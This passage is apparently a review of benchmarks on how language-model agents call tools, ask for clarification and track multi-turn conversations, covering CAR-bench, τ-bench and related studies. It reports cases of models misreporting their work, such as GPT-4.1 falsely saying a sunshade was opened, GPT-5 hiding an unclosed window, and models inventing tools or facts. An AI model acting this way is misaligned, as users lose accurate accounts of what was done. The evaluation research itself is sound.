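Each figure is based on 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each pair once, so small differences between models mean little. But all four models did best by a wide margin when the tool was missing. This may be because a model can find that a tool is missing by checking the list of tools, but has to think of a second reading to notice that a request is ambiguous.

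Models also declined too late. Seven of them cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In some tasks, the problem became visible only in a tool's result, and in 74% of the failures on those tasks, the model carried on after receiving that result.

### CAR-bench

CAR-bench combines missing tools, missing data and ambiguity in one realistic setting and repeats every task. Kirmayr and colleagues, two of whom work at BMW, built a simulated car with 58 tools, of which 29 look something up, 27 change something and two only help the model organise its work. The model must also follow 19 rules, such as getting the driver's confirmation before opening the sunroof in bad weather. Software checks 12 of the rules and a model judge checks the other seven. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays the driver, using a script and an assigned personality.

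There are three kinds of task:

- *Ordinary* (100 tasks): the driver's request has one correct outcome, which takes between one and nine actions.
- *Unsatisfiable* (90 tasks): Kirmayr and colleagues removed a tool, one of its arguments or part of its result. The model has to tell the driver what it can't do.
- *Ambiguous* (50 tasks): the request or the data leaves several options open. The model has to find the answer in the car's data or, if that fails, ask.

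The model must resolve ambiguity using a fixed order of precedence: the car's strict rules, the driver's explicit request, stored preferences, default rules, and then context, such as which windows are open. It may ask only if at least two valid options remain. It can therefore fail by guessing or by asking something it could have looked up.

On ordinary and ambiguous tasks, the model passes only if it makes the necessary lookups, every change it makes is correct, and the car ends up in the right state. A wrong change counts as a failure even if the model reverses it, because a window that opens unexpectedly could distract the driver. On unsatisfiable tasks, the model must admit the limitation without breaking a rule or making an invalid call. The simulated driver knows what is missing and reports whether the model admitted it.

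Each model attempts every task three times. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over T tasks

pass@3 = (1/T) Σ max(r₁, r₂, r₃) and pass^3 = (1/T) Σ r₁r₂r₃.

Each cell of the table gives pass@3 and then pass^3, in percent. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, and pass^3 is the share that it solved every time.

| Model | Ordinary | Unsatisfiable | Ambiguous |
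|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 93 / 80 | 71 / 48 | 68 / 46 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 88 / 66 | 82 / 60 | 68 / 36 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 85 / 61 | 81 / 57 | 70 / 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 86 / 67 | 74 / 52 | 66 / 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 83 / 63 | 71 / 46 | 62 / 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 80 / 59 | 75 / 41 | 52 / 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, automatic thinking | 80 / 53 | 71 / 34 | 50 / 28 |
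| GPT-4.1 | 69 / 57 | 45 / 31 | 46 / 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 / 48 | 52 / 32 | 34 / 22 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 77 / 45 | 62 / 27 | 50 / 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, thinking | 42 / 36 | 60 / 37 | 28 / 12 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 42 / 26 | 32 / 11 | 16 / 12 |

"Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. On the 50 ambiguous tasks, GPT-5 succeeded every time on 18, sometimes on 16 and never on the other 16. With so few tasks, the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 is only two tasks. The newest model here dates from early 2026, so current ones may well score higher.

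Kirmayr and colleagues also read the failed conversations of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. About 90% of GPT-5's failures on ambiguous tasks came from acting before it had the necessary information. On unsatisfiable tasks, GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done things it hadn't. In one case it had no tool for the sunshade, so it called the sunroof tool twice and told the driver that the sunshade was fully open. GPT-5 more often didn't tell the user that something was missing. The assistant must close any window that is more than 20% open before turning on the air conditioning. GPT-5 received "unknown" for the position of a rear window and closed only the driver's. It then told the driver that the air conditioning was on and the driver's window was closed, but didn't mention the rear one. This omission is arguably worse for the driver than GPT-4.1's false claim, because the driver has no reason to check.

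In five rounds of GPT-5 runs, mistakes by the simulated driver alone lowered the share of tasks solved all five times by 6 points on ordinary tasks, 9 on unsatisfiable ones and 8 on ambiguous ones. The scores are therefore somewhat too low, but by much less than the 32-point gap between GPT-5's two figures for ambiguous tasks.

### Does reasoning make models invent tools?

In the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on unsatisfiable tasks with thinking than without. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite effect for other models.

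They wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model judge counted the replies in which the model made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one. Yin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on tasks that need tools. They did this once with a written reasoning step before each action and once without:

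| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Invention, no tools | Invention or misuse, irrelevant tool | Reward on training-type tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The model trained with reasoning became better at using tools but much worse at detecting when it had none. Its score on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the decline. Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the rate of invented tool calls.

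Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase. Their comparison is careful, but the version with reasoning also learned far more from the training, judging by its reward, so it may have changed more in every respect. Turning on thinking mode in Qwen3 models had much smaller effects when no tools were available. The rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.1% to 8.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one. With an irrelevant tool present, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8% for the smaller model and from 46.6% to 50.7% for the larger.

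Together with CAR-bench, this suggests that reasoning training can make small models invent tools, probably when it rewards finishing tasks and gives no credit for declining. It doesn't show that reasoning models in general invent tools more often, since the models with thinking in CAR-bench were usually more honest than those without.

The remedies Yin and colleagues tried were disappointing. Telling the trained model not to use tools it didn't have lowered its invention rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but it also lowered the reward on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

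### Steering the choice

Developers can also try to change a model's behaviour while it runs by using activation steering. This method adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state h, the numbers it computes at some layer. The new state is h′ = h + αv, where v is a direction associated with the wanted behaviour and α sets the strength. A simple way to find v is to average the states for examples of that behaviour and subtract the average for examples of other behaviours.

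In *RealControlBench* (October 2026), Cai, Hu and colleagues tested whether this can push a model towards calling, clarifying or abstaining. They found the directions using 8,100 pairs of responses from When2Call's training data, 2,700 for each behaviour. To test single decisions, they used 3,109 When2Call requests without the multiple-choice answers. If the model correctly asked or declined, a script supplied the missing value or tool, and the model then had to make the right call. They also used 600 multi-turn conversations from BFCL, of which 200 were ordinary, 200 had a missing parameter and 200 had a missing function.

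The table shows percentages for each model unchanged, then with a written instruction, then with the steering method that did best on that measure.

| Model | Right first decision | Right call after the follow-up | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0 / 40.5 / 42.0 | 13.0 / 24.5 / 18.3 | 8.3 / 9.5 / 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7 / 41.0 / 29.2 | 2.0 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 3.0 / 4.7 / 7.0 |
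| Gemma-2-9B | 38.7 / 65.7 / 46.3 | 20.5 / 45.3 / 26.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.2 |

A plain instruction usually worked better than steering, even though the comparison favors steering by using the best of several steering methods for each figure. On Qwen3-8B, steering produced slightly more correct first decisions but fewer correct calls afterwards, so a test of first decisions alone would have wrongly ranked it higher. Steering had a tiny lead in multi-turn conversations, amounting to six out of 600 for Qwen3-8B. Larger models may respond differently from the small ones tested here. For now, a developer has little reason to prefer steering to an instruction for this purpose.

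### Asking too much and guessing too much

In principle, a model should ask rather than guess when (1 − p)L > c, where p is the probability that its guess is right, L is the loss from a wrong call and c is the burden of asking. If the user is equally likely to mean either of two Saturday flights and an $85 charge is at stake, the model should clearly ask. When it is only searching for flights, a wrong guess does almost no harm, so it should just search.

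Models don't seem to weigh the stakes this way. In AgentAbstain, they correctly declined or asked on 58.5% of the relevant tasks in which acting would change something, and on 61.8% of those that only called for a report.

Telling agents to ask more or fewer questions doesn't solve the problem either. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents data-science tasks with two equally plausible columns to predict. With nobody to ask, the agents built a model for the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs, about what choosing at random would give, and almost never mentioned the ambiguity in their final answers. When they could ask one question, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.32 to 0.52, compared with 0.61 on the original, clear tasks. But the agents were poor at deciding when to ask. Encouraging them to ask led to needless questions on clear tasks, while discouraging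 them led to silent guesses on ambiguous ones. With the discouraging prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly ideal, asking about the unclear column 94% of the time and never asking on clear tasks. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked in a second set of tasks, which left out how the result would be scored.

Recall and precision measure whether agents ask too little or ask needlessly. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) defines recall as the share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asks, and precision as the share of underspecified tasks among those on which it asks. In iPrefBench, no agent asked for more than 44.3% of the details that only the user could give, and precision was between 60% and 77%, so the agents asked too little and still asked needless questions. Newer models have the same problem. On PersonaCUABench's information tasks, GPT-6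 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions from all models, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and only 24% something the user had left out.

Needless questions can make an agent less likely to complete its task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), allowing a moderate number of questions raised the success rate on airline and retail tasks from about 15% to over 21%, but allowing more lowered it again.

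A benchmark's scoring can hide all of this. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which agents reached the correct final state on ambiguous requests. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two readings were still possible. Its guess was lucky, and a score based on the final state gave it full marks. AM-Bench's completion rate favours guessing even more, because an agent that stops to ask gets no reply and its task counts as unfinished. CAR-bench's unsatisfiable tasks favour declining instead. An assistant that declined everything could in principle earn much of the credit on them, though it would fail the ordinary tasks. Paired tasks address both problems, but they still count a needless question about the fan the same as a wrong bank transfer.

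## Keeping track through a conversation

When the Boston customer sends a second message, the model has to work out what it changes. "Make it Sunday instead" replaces the date but leaves the booking, the route and the wish for a morning flight, none of which the message mentions. The right function call also depends on what the model has already done. If it has only searched for flights, it just needs to search again, but if it has already moved the booking to Saturday, it has to change the booking again, perhaps for another fee.

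Later messages add difficulty in several ways:

- *References back*: the customer writes "the earlier one", and the model has to find the flight this means.
- *Corrected values*: the customer replaces one value, and the model has to use the new one while keeping the rest.
- *Changed goals*: the customer gives up on the new flight and wants a refund, which needs a different tool.
- *Facts in pieces*: the customer gives the day first and mentions two messages later that they must land before noon.

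A correction can also affect values that the user never mentioned. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation about a flight from Manila to Naples. After the assistant has looked up the Italian airport's code and listed two flights, the user writes that they meant Naples, Florida. The assistant has to recognise that this code is wrong, find the right one, and search again with the same departure city and date.

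### Fixed transcripts and live dialogue

Researchers test conversations in three ways, which differ in how much they decide beforehand.

| Method | What the researchers fix | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transcript | The whole conversation up to the tested call | Which kinds of message lead to a wrong next call | Whether a model recovers from its own mistakes |
| Scripted user | The user's messages | Whether mistakes build up over a conversation | How a user would react to an unexpected reply |
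| Live dialogue | The user's goal and some hidden facts | Whether the model gets the user to the goal | Exactly which difference between two conversations caused a failure |

Suppose a model books a flight for 13 December instead of 12 December. In a fixed transcript, the next test item shows the correct booking, so the mistake doesn't carry over. With a scripted user, as in BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the wrong booking remains, but the user's next message may not reflect it. In a live dialogue, the user learns that the date is wrong and complains, and the model has to correct the booking.

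Testing on fixed transcripts takes few resources and gives every model the same history. But it can penalise a model that would have reached the goal by another route. It can also make later calls easier, because the history contains correct calls to imitate.

In a live dialogue, the simulated user is usually another language model. It receives a goal, some facts that the tested model can't see, the conversation so far, and rules such as revealing a fact only when asked. After each reply, it writes the user's next message, as the simulated driver did in CAR-bench. Two tested models therefore never have quite the same conversation, and the simulated user's mistakes can affect their scores.

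### Corrections, references and changed goals

*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed transcripts to test models as phone assistants. The transcripts draw on popular apps and anonymised user logs, in which 76% of requests were shorter than ten tokens. Language models generated the 1,063 tools and the conversations, and people checked them. The tested model writes a call after every user message, even if some values are still missing, and software compares the call with what the user has said so far. If the model makes its first error after k correct turns in a conversation of n turns, its progress rate is k/n.

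In the version Wang and colleagues published in 2025, one user asks for a train to Washington and then corrects the destination to Boston. In a variant, the user asks about a different destination after the assistant has made the call. Other users answer a question by referring to something outside the conversation, such as the time mentioned on Facebook. The table gives progress rates for matching conversations, first without and then with each complication.

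| Model | Value changed before the call | Value changed after the call | Value given by reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.7% → 72.5% | 72.0% → 63.9% | 76.6% → 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% → 68.7% | 68.5% → 56.5% | 74.4% → 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.3% → 62.0% | 65.7% → 58.6% | 72.6% → 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.1% → 60.3% | 63.2% → 57.4% | 65.9% → 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7% → 45.8% | 51.7% → 41.8% | 58.1% → 50.0% |

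The larger models handled corrections well before the call, but every model did worse when the change came afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest that models treat a request as complete once the call is finished. Some of the drop may also come from how the score is calculated. The late change adds a turn, which lowers the score of a conversation that had already gone wrong. For example, two correct turns out of four make 50%, but two out of five make 40%.

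The models ranked differently when the user's goal changed. In 1,098 conversations, the user switched to a request that the available tools couldn't handle, and the model had to signal that the current task was over. Qwen2.5-72B did so 89.8% of the time, GPT-4o 76.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.7%, although Claude had handled corrected values best.

The type of error also changed as the conversation went on. At the first turn, when the user had given few facts, models often added arguments that didn't belong in the call. By the last turn, all ten models did this less, but nine left out necessary arguments more often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of invented arguments fell from 36.8% to 15.2%, while the rate of missing ones rose from 1.6% to 22.1%.

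One remedy is to have ordinary software do some of the tracking. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first learned to ask for missing values itself. The second wrote an incomplete call after each message, and software compared the call with the schema to find what was missing. On 100 new conversations, the second version succeeded 84% of the time and the first 68%.

CONFETTI has fewer conversations, 109, but linguists wrote them, playing both the user and the assistant. They contain 506 points where the assistant should make a call. Amazon's Nova Pro did best with just over 40%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 35%. The grading may partly explain these low scores, because it adapts BFCL's tree check, which Agarwal and colleagues found far too strict for this collection.

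CONFETTI has only 5 to 15 examples of each conversation type, such as a corrected goal or an ambiguous one, which is too few to tell which type is hardest. The effect of needing several calls is much clearer. Nova Pro scored 53% when it needed one call before replying to the user and 17% when it needed two. If both calls had been as easy as a single one, it would have scored about 28% (0.53²). A mistake in the first call can't explain the shortfall, because the software put the correct first call into the history before the model made the second.

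Longer conversations weren't consistently harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 41% in conversations with six to ten user messages to 21% in longer ones, while Llama 3.1 405B's rose from 30% to 39%. The longest group had only 25 examples, so neither change is strong evidence.

Alkhouli and colleagues also checked what kind of reply each model gave. On the 110 turns where the human-written reply asked the user something, Llama 3.1 70B made a function call on 81 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 29.

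### Switching between topics

A conversation can also contain several unrelated requests. In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Myung (2026) had GPT-5 write conversations of 6 to 16 turns that moved between weather, news, sums, share prices, recipes and word meanings. Each tested model had to choose one of six tools. When the same kind of request came on its own, every model chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

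| Model | Right tool amid mixed topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47% |
| Ministral 8B | 37% |

Accuracy depended little on the length of the conversation, but it fell from 98% with two tools to 64% with five, then rose to 71% with six. In one typical error, a model that had just used the share-price tool used it again when the user asked about the weather in Paris. Myung attributes the poor results to smaller models' lack of capacity, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B did far better than Qwen3-32B.

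In a second test, models had to extract the date, time and party size from a restaurant conversation. They got all three right 85% of the time when the user had changed their mind, and 91% when the user had mentioned someone else's booking. The answer key may be wrong in some cases. In a printed example, the user wants a table at seven and a friend has booked one at six, yet six is marked as correct.

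### One instruction in several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of receiving facts in pieces by giving models the same task in one message and in several. One task, taken from BFCL, is to make a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. In the split version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then adds the two artists one at a time, and finally divides up the minutes.

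GPT-4o-mini played the user. It received all the pieces and the conversation so far, chose the piece that fitted best, such as one that answered a question, and reworded it slightly. It revealed at most one piece per message. Whenever the tested model attempted a solution, software scored it, and the conversation ended when an attempt was correct or the pieces ran out. A review of several hundred conversations found errors that hurt the tested model in less than 2% of them.

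Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on about 600 instructions, ten times in each condition. Scores fell by 39% on average when the instruction was split. Only one of the six kinds of task involves tools, and there the models wrote calls that nobody ran. These are the results for that task:

| Model | Original, one message | All pieces, one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
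| Command A | 98.5% | 98.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 89.8% | 91.5% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of all 15 | 90.0% | 89.5% | 50.8% |

The middle column shows that rewording the instruction did no harm. The models failed because the pieces arrived separately. They tended to attempt a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then hold on to those assumptions when new facts arrived. With real tools, this would be worse than the scores suggest, because Laban and colleagues credit a model with its best attempt. A premature call doesn't lower the model's score, but in a real airline system it would already have changed the customer's booking.

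Across the six tasks, Laban and colleagues attribute most of the decline to unreliability, which they define as the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores on the same instruction. The gap more than doubled, while the 90th percentile fell by only 16%. These measures are crude for tool calls, which are either right or wrong. A model that succeeds in two runs out of ten and one that succeeds in eight both get a 90th percentile of 100 and a gap of 100. For tool calls, the finding therefore means only that models could still succeed sometimes.

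Splitting an instruction into just two messages caused a large drop in scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, although the 31 instructions in that test were unusually complex. Telling models in advance that the facts would come in pieces raised scores by only about one point. Repeating all earlier facts in each new message helped somewhat more, raising GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks, including the tool task, from 59.1% to 65.3%. That was still far below the 93.0% GPT-4o averaged with the original instructions.

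### Lost ability or misunderstood intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores fall but dispute the explanation. They argue that models learn in training to give a helpful provisional answer based on what a typical user would want. If the user then adds a fact without objecting to that answer, the model takes this as approval. On this view, the model can still do the task but is working on the wrong one. Liu and colleagues express this as

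P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summing over possible intents I,

where R is the response and C is the conversation. The first factor is the chance of the response given a particular intent, and the second is the probability that the model assigns to that intent.

Their remedy targets the second factor. Another model, the mediator, reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant then carries out. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which a further model derived by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions. Liu and colleagues used five examples per task for this and left them out of the test. The gains on the tool task were very large:

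| Model | One message | Several messages | Several messages, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.7% | 45.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.2% | 35.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92.2% | 42.3% | 88.0% |

These results support the claim that models remain able to write the call, though Laban and colleagues' middle column had already suggested this. They also show that newer models still had the problem.

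Liu and colleagues are less convincing when they also claim that the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intent. That is true after the first message, but by the last one the user has supplied every piece, and most models score above 90% when they get the same pieces in a single message. Something in the conversation must be interfering, most plausibly the model's own earlier attempts. Consistent with this, one of the mediator's rules is to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies.

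A comparison between the two papers supports the same conclusion. On the same four tasks, GPT-4o-mini averaged 61.8% when the user repeated the earlier facts in each message and 66.5% when the user restated everything at the end. Both methods leave the failed attempts in the conversation. The model averaged 73.9% with the mediator, which removes them. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues also put the pieces in a more logical order. For a developer, the mediator adds a model call per message, but a user can get a similar benefit without one by starting a new conversation with all the facts in the first message.

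### ToolTurns

The split-instruction experiments have a live user but no working tools, and each conversation has only one goal. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) combines live dialogue with a large set of tools and several requests. Its 2,620 problems cover 11,004 endpoints, the individual operations that a model can call, from the commercial marketplace that ToolBench used. Each problem gives the model an average of 26.5 endpoints.

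Each problem starts with a deliberately vague request. In one, the user has heard about a big game and wants to know when it is. The facts withheld from the model are "NBA", "Los Angeles", "Lakers" and "October". GPT-4o-mini wrote the requests and two to four withheld facts for each.

The model can call tools, send the user a message, or finish with an answer. If it sends a message, Qwen3-32B, playing the user, receives the withheld facts and must work the relevant ones naturally into its reply without listing them all at once. If the model finishes, Qwen3-32B writes a follow-up request that builds on the conversation and needs one operation. The dialogue ends after two follow-ups. Like a real customer, the simulated user sees only the messages, not the tool calls or their results. Qwen3-32B checks each of its messages for 11 kinds of fault, such as ignoring a question or inventing something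 the assistant said, and rewrites it if necessary before sending it.

Tool results come from stored responses. When no stored response exists, a language model imitates the service. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges each of the three requests separately and passes it only if the answer fully meets the user's need. Its verdicts agreed substantially with human ones (Cohen's kappa 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

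| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All requests | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 69.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 67.9% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 67.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7% | 63.9% | 62.0% | 64.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 61.0% | 29.0% |
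| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.6% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 60.9% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 57.0% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2% | 51.5% | 49.0% | 55.2% | 24.9% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of requests but completed all three in only 39.8% of dialogues. If its successes had been independent, it would have completed all three in about 34% (0.696³). The difference, roughly 160 dialogues, suggests that successes tend to occur together, as do failures. The clustering is modest, because if the failures had overlapped as much as possible, Opus could have completed up to 65.4% of dialogues, its success rate on the first follow-up. Most of the gap between 69.6% and 39.8% therefore comes from having to succeed three times.

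Gholami and colleagues suggest that the clustering may occur because some problems are harder than others, or because a model that finds the right tool and facts early keeps benefiting from them. Their transcripts contain an example related to each explanation, though both examples are failures. In a problem about a Samsung phone, the tool's list of brands stops at Lenovo, so no model could look the phone up, and GPT-5.4-mini failed all three requests. In the basketball problem, GPT-OSS correctly asked which game the user meant but then invented the dates of three Lakers games. The user believed it and asked about one of those games, so both follow-ups concerned a game with an invented date. A fixed transcript would have replaced the invented dates with correct ones before the next request.

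A high rating for conversation quality is a poor guide to success here. A judge also rated each dialogue for qualities such as consistency and efficiency, and GPT-5.4-mini got the highest overall rating despite resolving the second-lowest share of requests. It made only 3.6 calls per dialogue. It called no services for 28.3% of first requests, and it succeeded on 44.3% of those.

All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request, but this doesn't prove that they lost track of the conversation. The judge is given only the part that concerns the current request. In one dialogue, Gemma 4 repeated a wallet balance that a tool had returned during the previous request, and the judge marked it as fabricated. Gemma hadn't made the balance up, though its answer may still have been wrong because a newer result conflicted with it. Nobody has measured how much of the decline comes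 from the judge missing earlier context. This problem matters less in benchmarks such as τ-bench, which check the service's records at the end of a conversation.

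## Checking what the calls changed

Comparing calls with a reference works well when a request has only one correct call, but longer tasks can usually be completed correctly in several ways. The model that moves the Boston customer's flight might search for flights once or three times and still put the customer on the same plane. Grading the model's final message instead can pass a failed task, because the message can sound plausible even when the record is wrong. Researchers have therefore turned to checking the backend state, which is the service's records that the tools read and change.

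*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes two conversations in which GPT-4o sounded right but left the records wrong. In the first, a shopper wanted to exchange a desk lamp for a dimmer one. GPT-4o offered two lamps as suitable, but one was as bright as the old lamp. The shopper chose that one, and GPT-4o truthfully reported that the exchange had gone through. In the second, a customer had mistyped her address. GPT-4o corrected it in her profile and in the order she asked about, but not in a second order it had also looked up. The customer hadn't mentioned that order, but a good assistant would have offered to correct it too.

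### One τ-bench task

τ-bench has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In the airline domain, the model has 13 tools, six of which can change the records of 500 users and 2,000 reservations. It also receives a written policy. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules, and the model has to apply the rest itself. GPT-4 plays the user, following an instruction that the tested model can't see.

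In one task, the user is Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy and not before 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and she wants the lowest price. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She would like to pay with two travel certificates. If the airline accepts only one, she wants to use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. Her instruction tells her not to volunteer anything. GPT-4o handled the task as follows:

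1. It asked for her user ID and the details of the trip, then looked up her profile, which listed gold membership and certificates worth $100 and $250.
2. It searched for direct flights and found two, leaving at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. She rejected both and mentioned the 11 a.m. limit for the first time.
3. It searched for flights with one stop and offered two evening routes through Atlanta. She took the cheaper one, at $255.
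4. It listed the details of the booking and asked her to confirm them and choose how to pay. She asked to use both certificates.
5. It explained that a booking can use only one, and proposed taking $250 from the larger certificate and $5 from the card. She agreed.
6. It called the booking tool with the flights, the passenger, the two payments, three free bags and no insurance.

When the user ends the conversation, software checks that the airline's database is identical to the one that the correct booking would have produced. The policy gives gold members in economy three free bags, but the booking tool doesn't enforce this rule, so the model must apply it. If GPT-4o had charged for one of the bags, the booking would have contained a wrong value and the task would have failed. Searches don't change the database, so the model can make them in any order. Yao and colleagues' scoring rule for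 τ-bench doesn't require one fixed sequence of actions, although *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) says that the benchmark does.

Some tasks also require the model to tell the user something. The full score is

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the databases match and r_output is 1 if the model's messages contain every required piece of text. Each is otherwise 0. A shopper who wants to know what she would save in two different ways, for example, must receive messages containing "54.04" and "41.64".

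This method works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so Mia Li's instruction specifies her second choice of payment. Yao and colleagues ran a GPT-4-turbo agent on each draft instruction and reworded it until they saw no ambiguity. They later ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked those the agent rarely or never solved.

The comparison detects any unwanted change that remains in the database, such as a second booking, even if nobody anticipated it, but it misses any rule violation that doesn't affect the final database. The policy requires an explicit "yes" from the user before any booking, but a model that skipped the question and booked the right flights would pass, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. A model could also tell Mia Li that her bags cost $150 and still pass, since her task has no required text.

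In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Removing the policy lowered its success rate from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks and from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. The shop tasks therefore depended mostly on common sense, while the airline tasks also tested whether the model could follow unfamiliar rules.

### When the user acts too

In τ-bench, the user can only talk, but a customer whose phone has no signal has to change the phone's settings, because the support agent can't operate it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which both sides have tools. The agent has 13 for the company's records, such as one for enabling roaming, and the simulated user has 30 for a mock phone, such as one for turning off airplane mode. Neither side can see everything, so the agent has to ask the user to check the phone.

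Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small faults, each defined by three kinds of function. For example, one function creates a fault by turning on airplane mode, another fixes it by turning airplane mode off, and a third checks that the phone has service again. Software combined these faults into 2,285 tasks and confirmed that each solution worked only after every step was complete. The benchmark uses 114 of these tasks, each with two to nine faults.

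The telecom tasks are scored by such final checks alone, and the databases don't have to match a reference. This allows for several ways of fixing the phone, but it is less strict about side effects. If the agent also got the user to change an unrelated setting, it would still pass the task unless a check covered that setting.

To measure how much harder it is to guide a user, Barres and colleagues also tested the agent alone, with all the tools and a written description of the problem. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to work through the user, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Even when the agent worked alone, its success rate fell as the number of actions increased.

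The tools also made the simulated user more reliable, probably because the user could read the state of the phone instead of making it up. Human reviewers found errors by the simulated user in 16% of these conversations, compared with 40% of those in the shop and 47% of those at the airline. Errors serious enough to prevent success occurred in 6%, 12% and 13%, respectively.

### Current scores

The table combines GPT-4.1's results from Barres and colleagues with newer results from three websites. Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on TauBench V2* lists the three open models, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* lists GPT-5.1. The test conditions may differ between these sources, so small gaps between rows mean little.

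| Model | Date | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | June 2025 | 56% | 74% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | April 2026 | 49.2% | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | 56.3% | 62.8% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | April 2026 | 66.0% | 62.6% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | – | – | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | – | – | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2026 | 80.0% | – | – |

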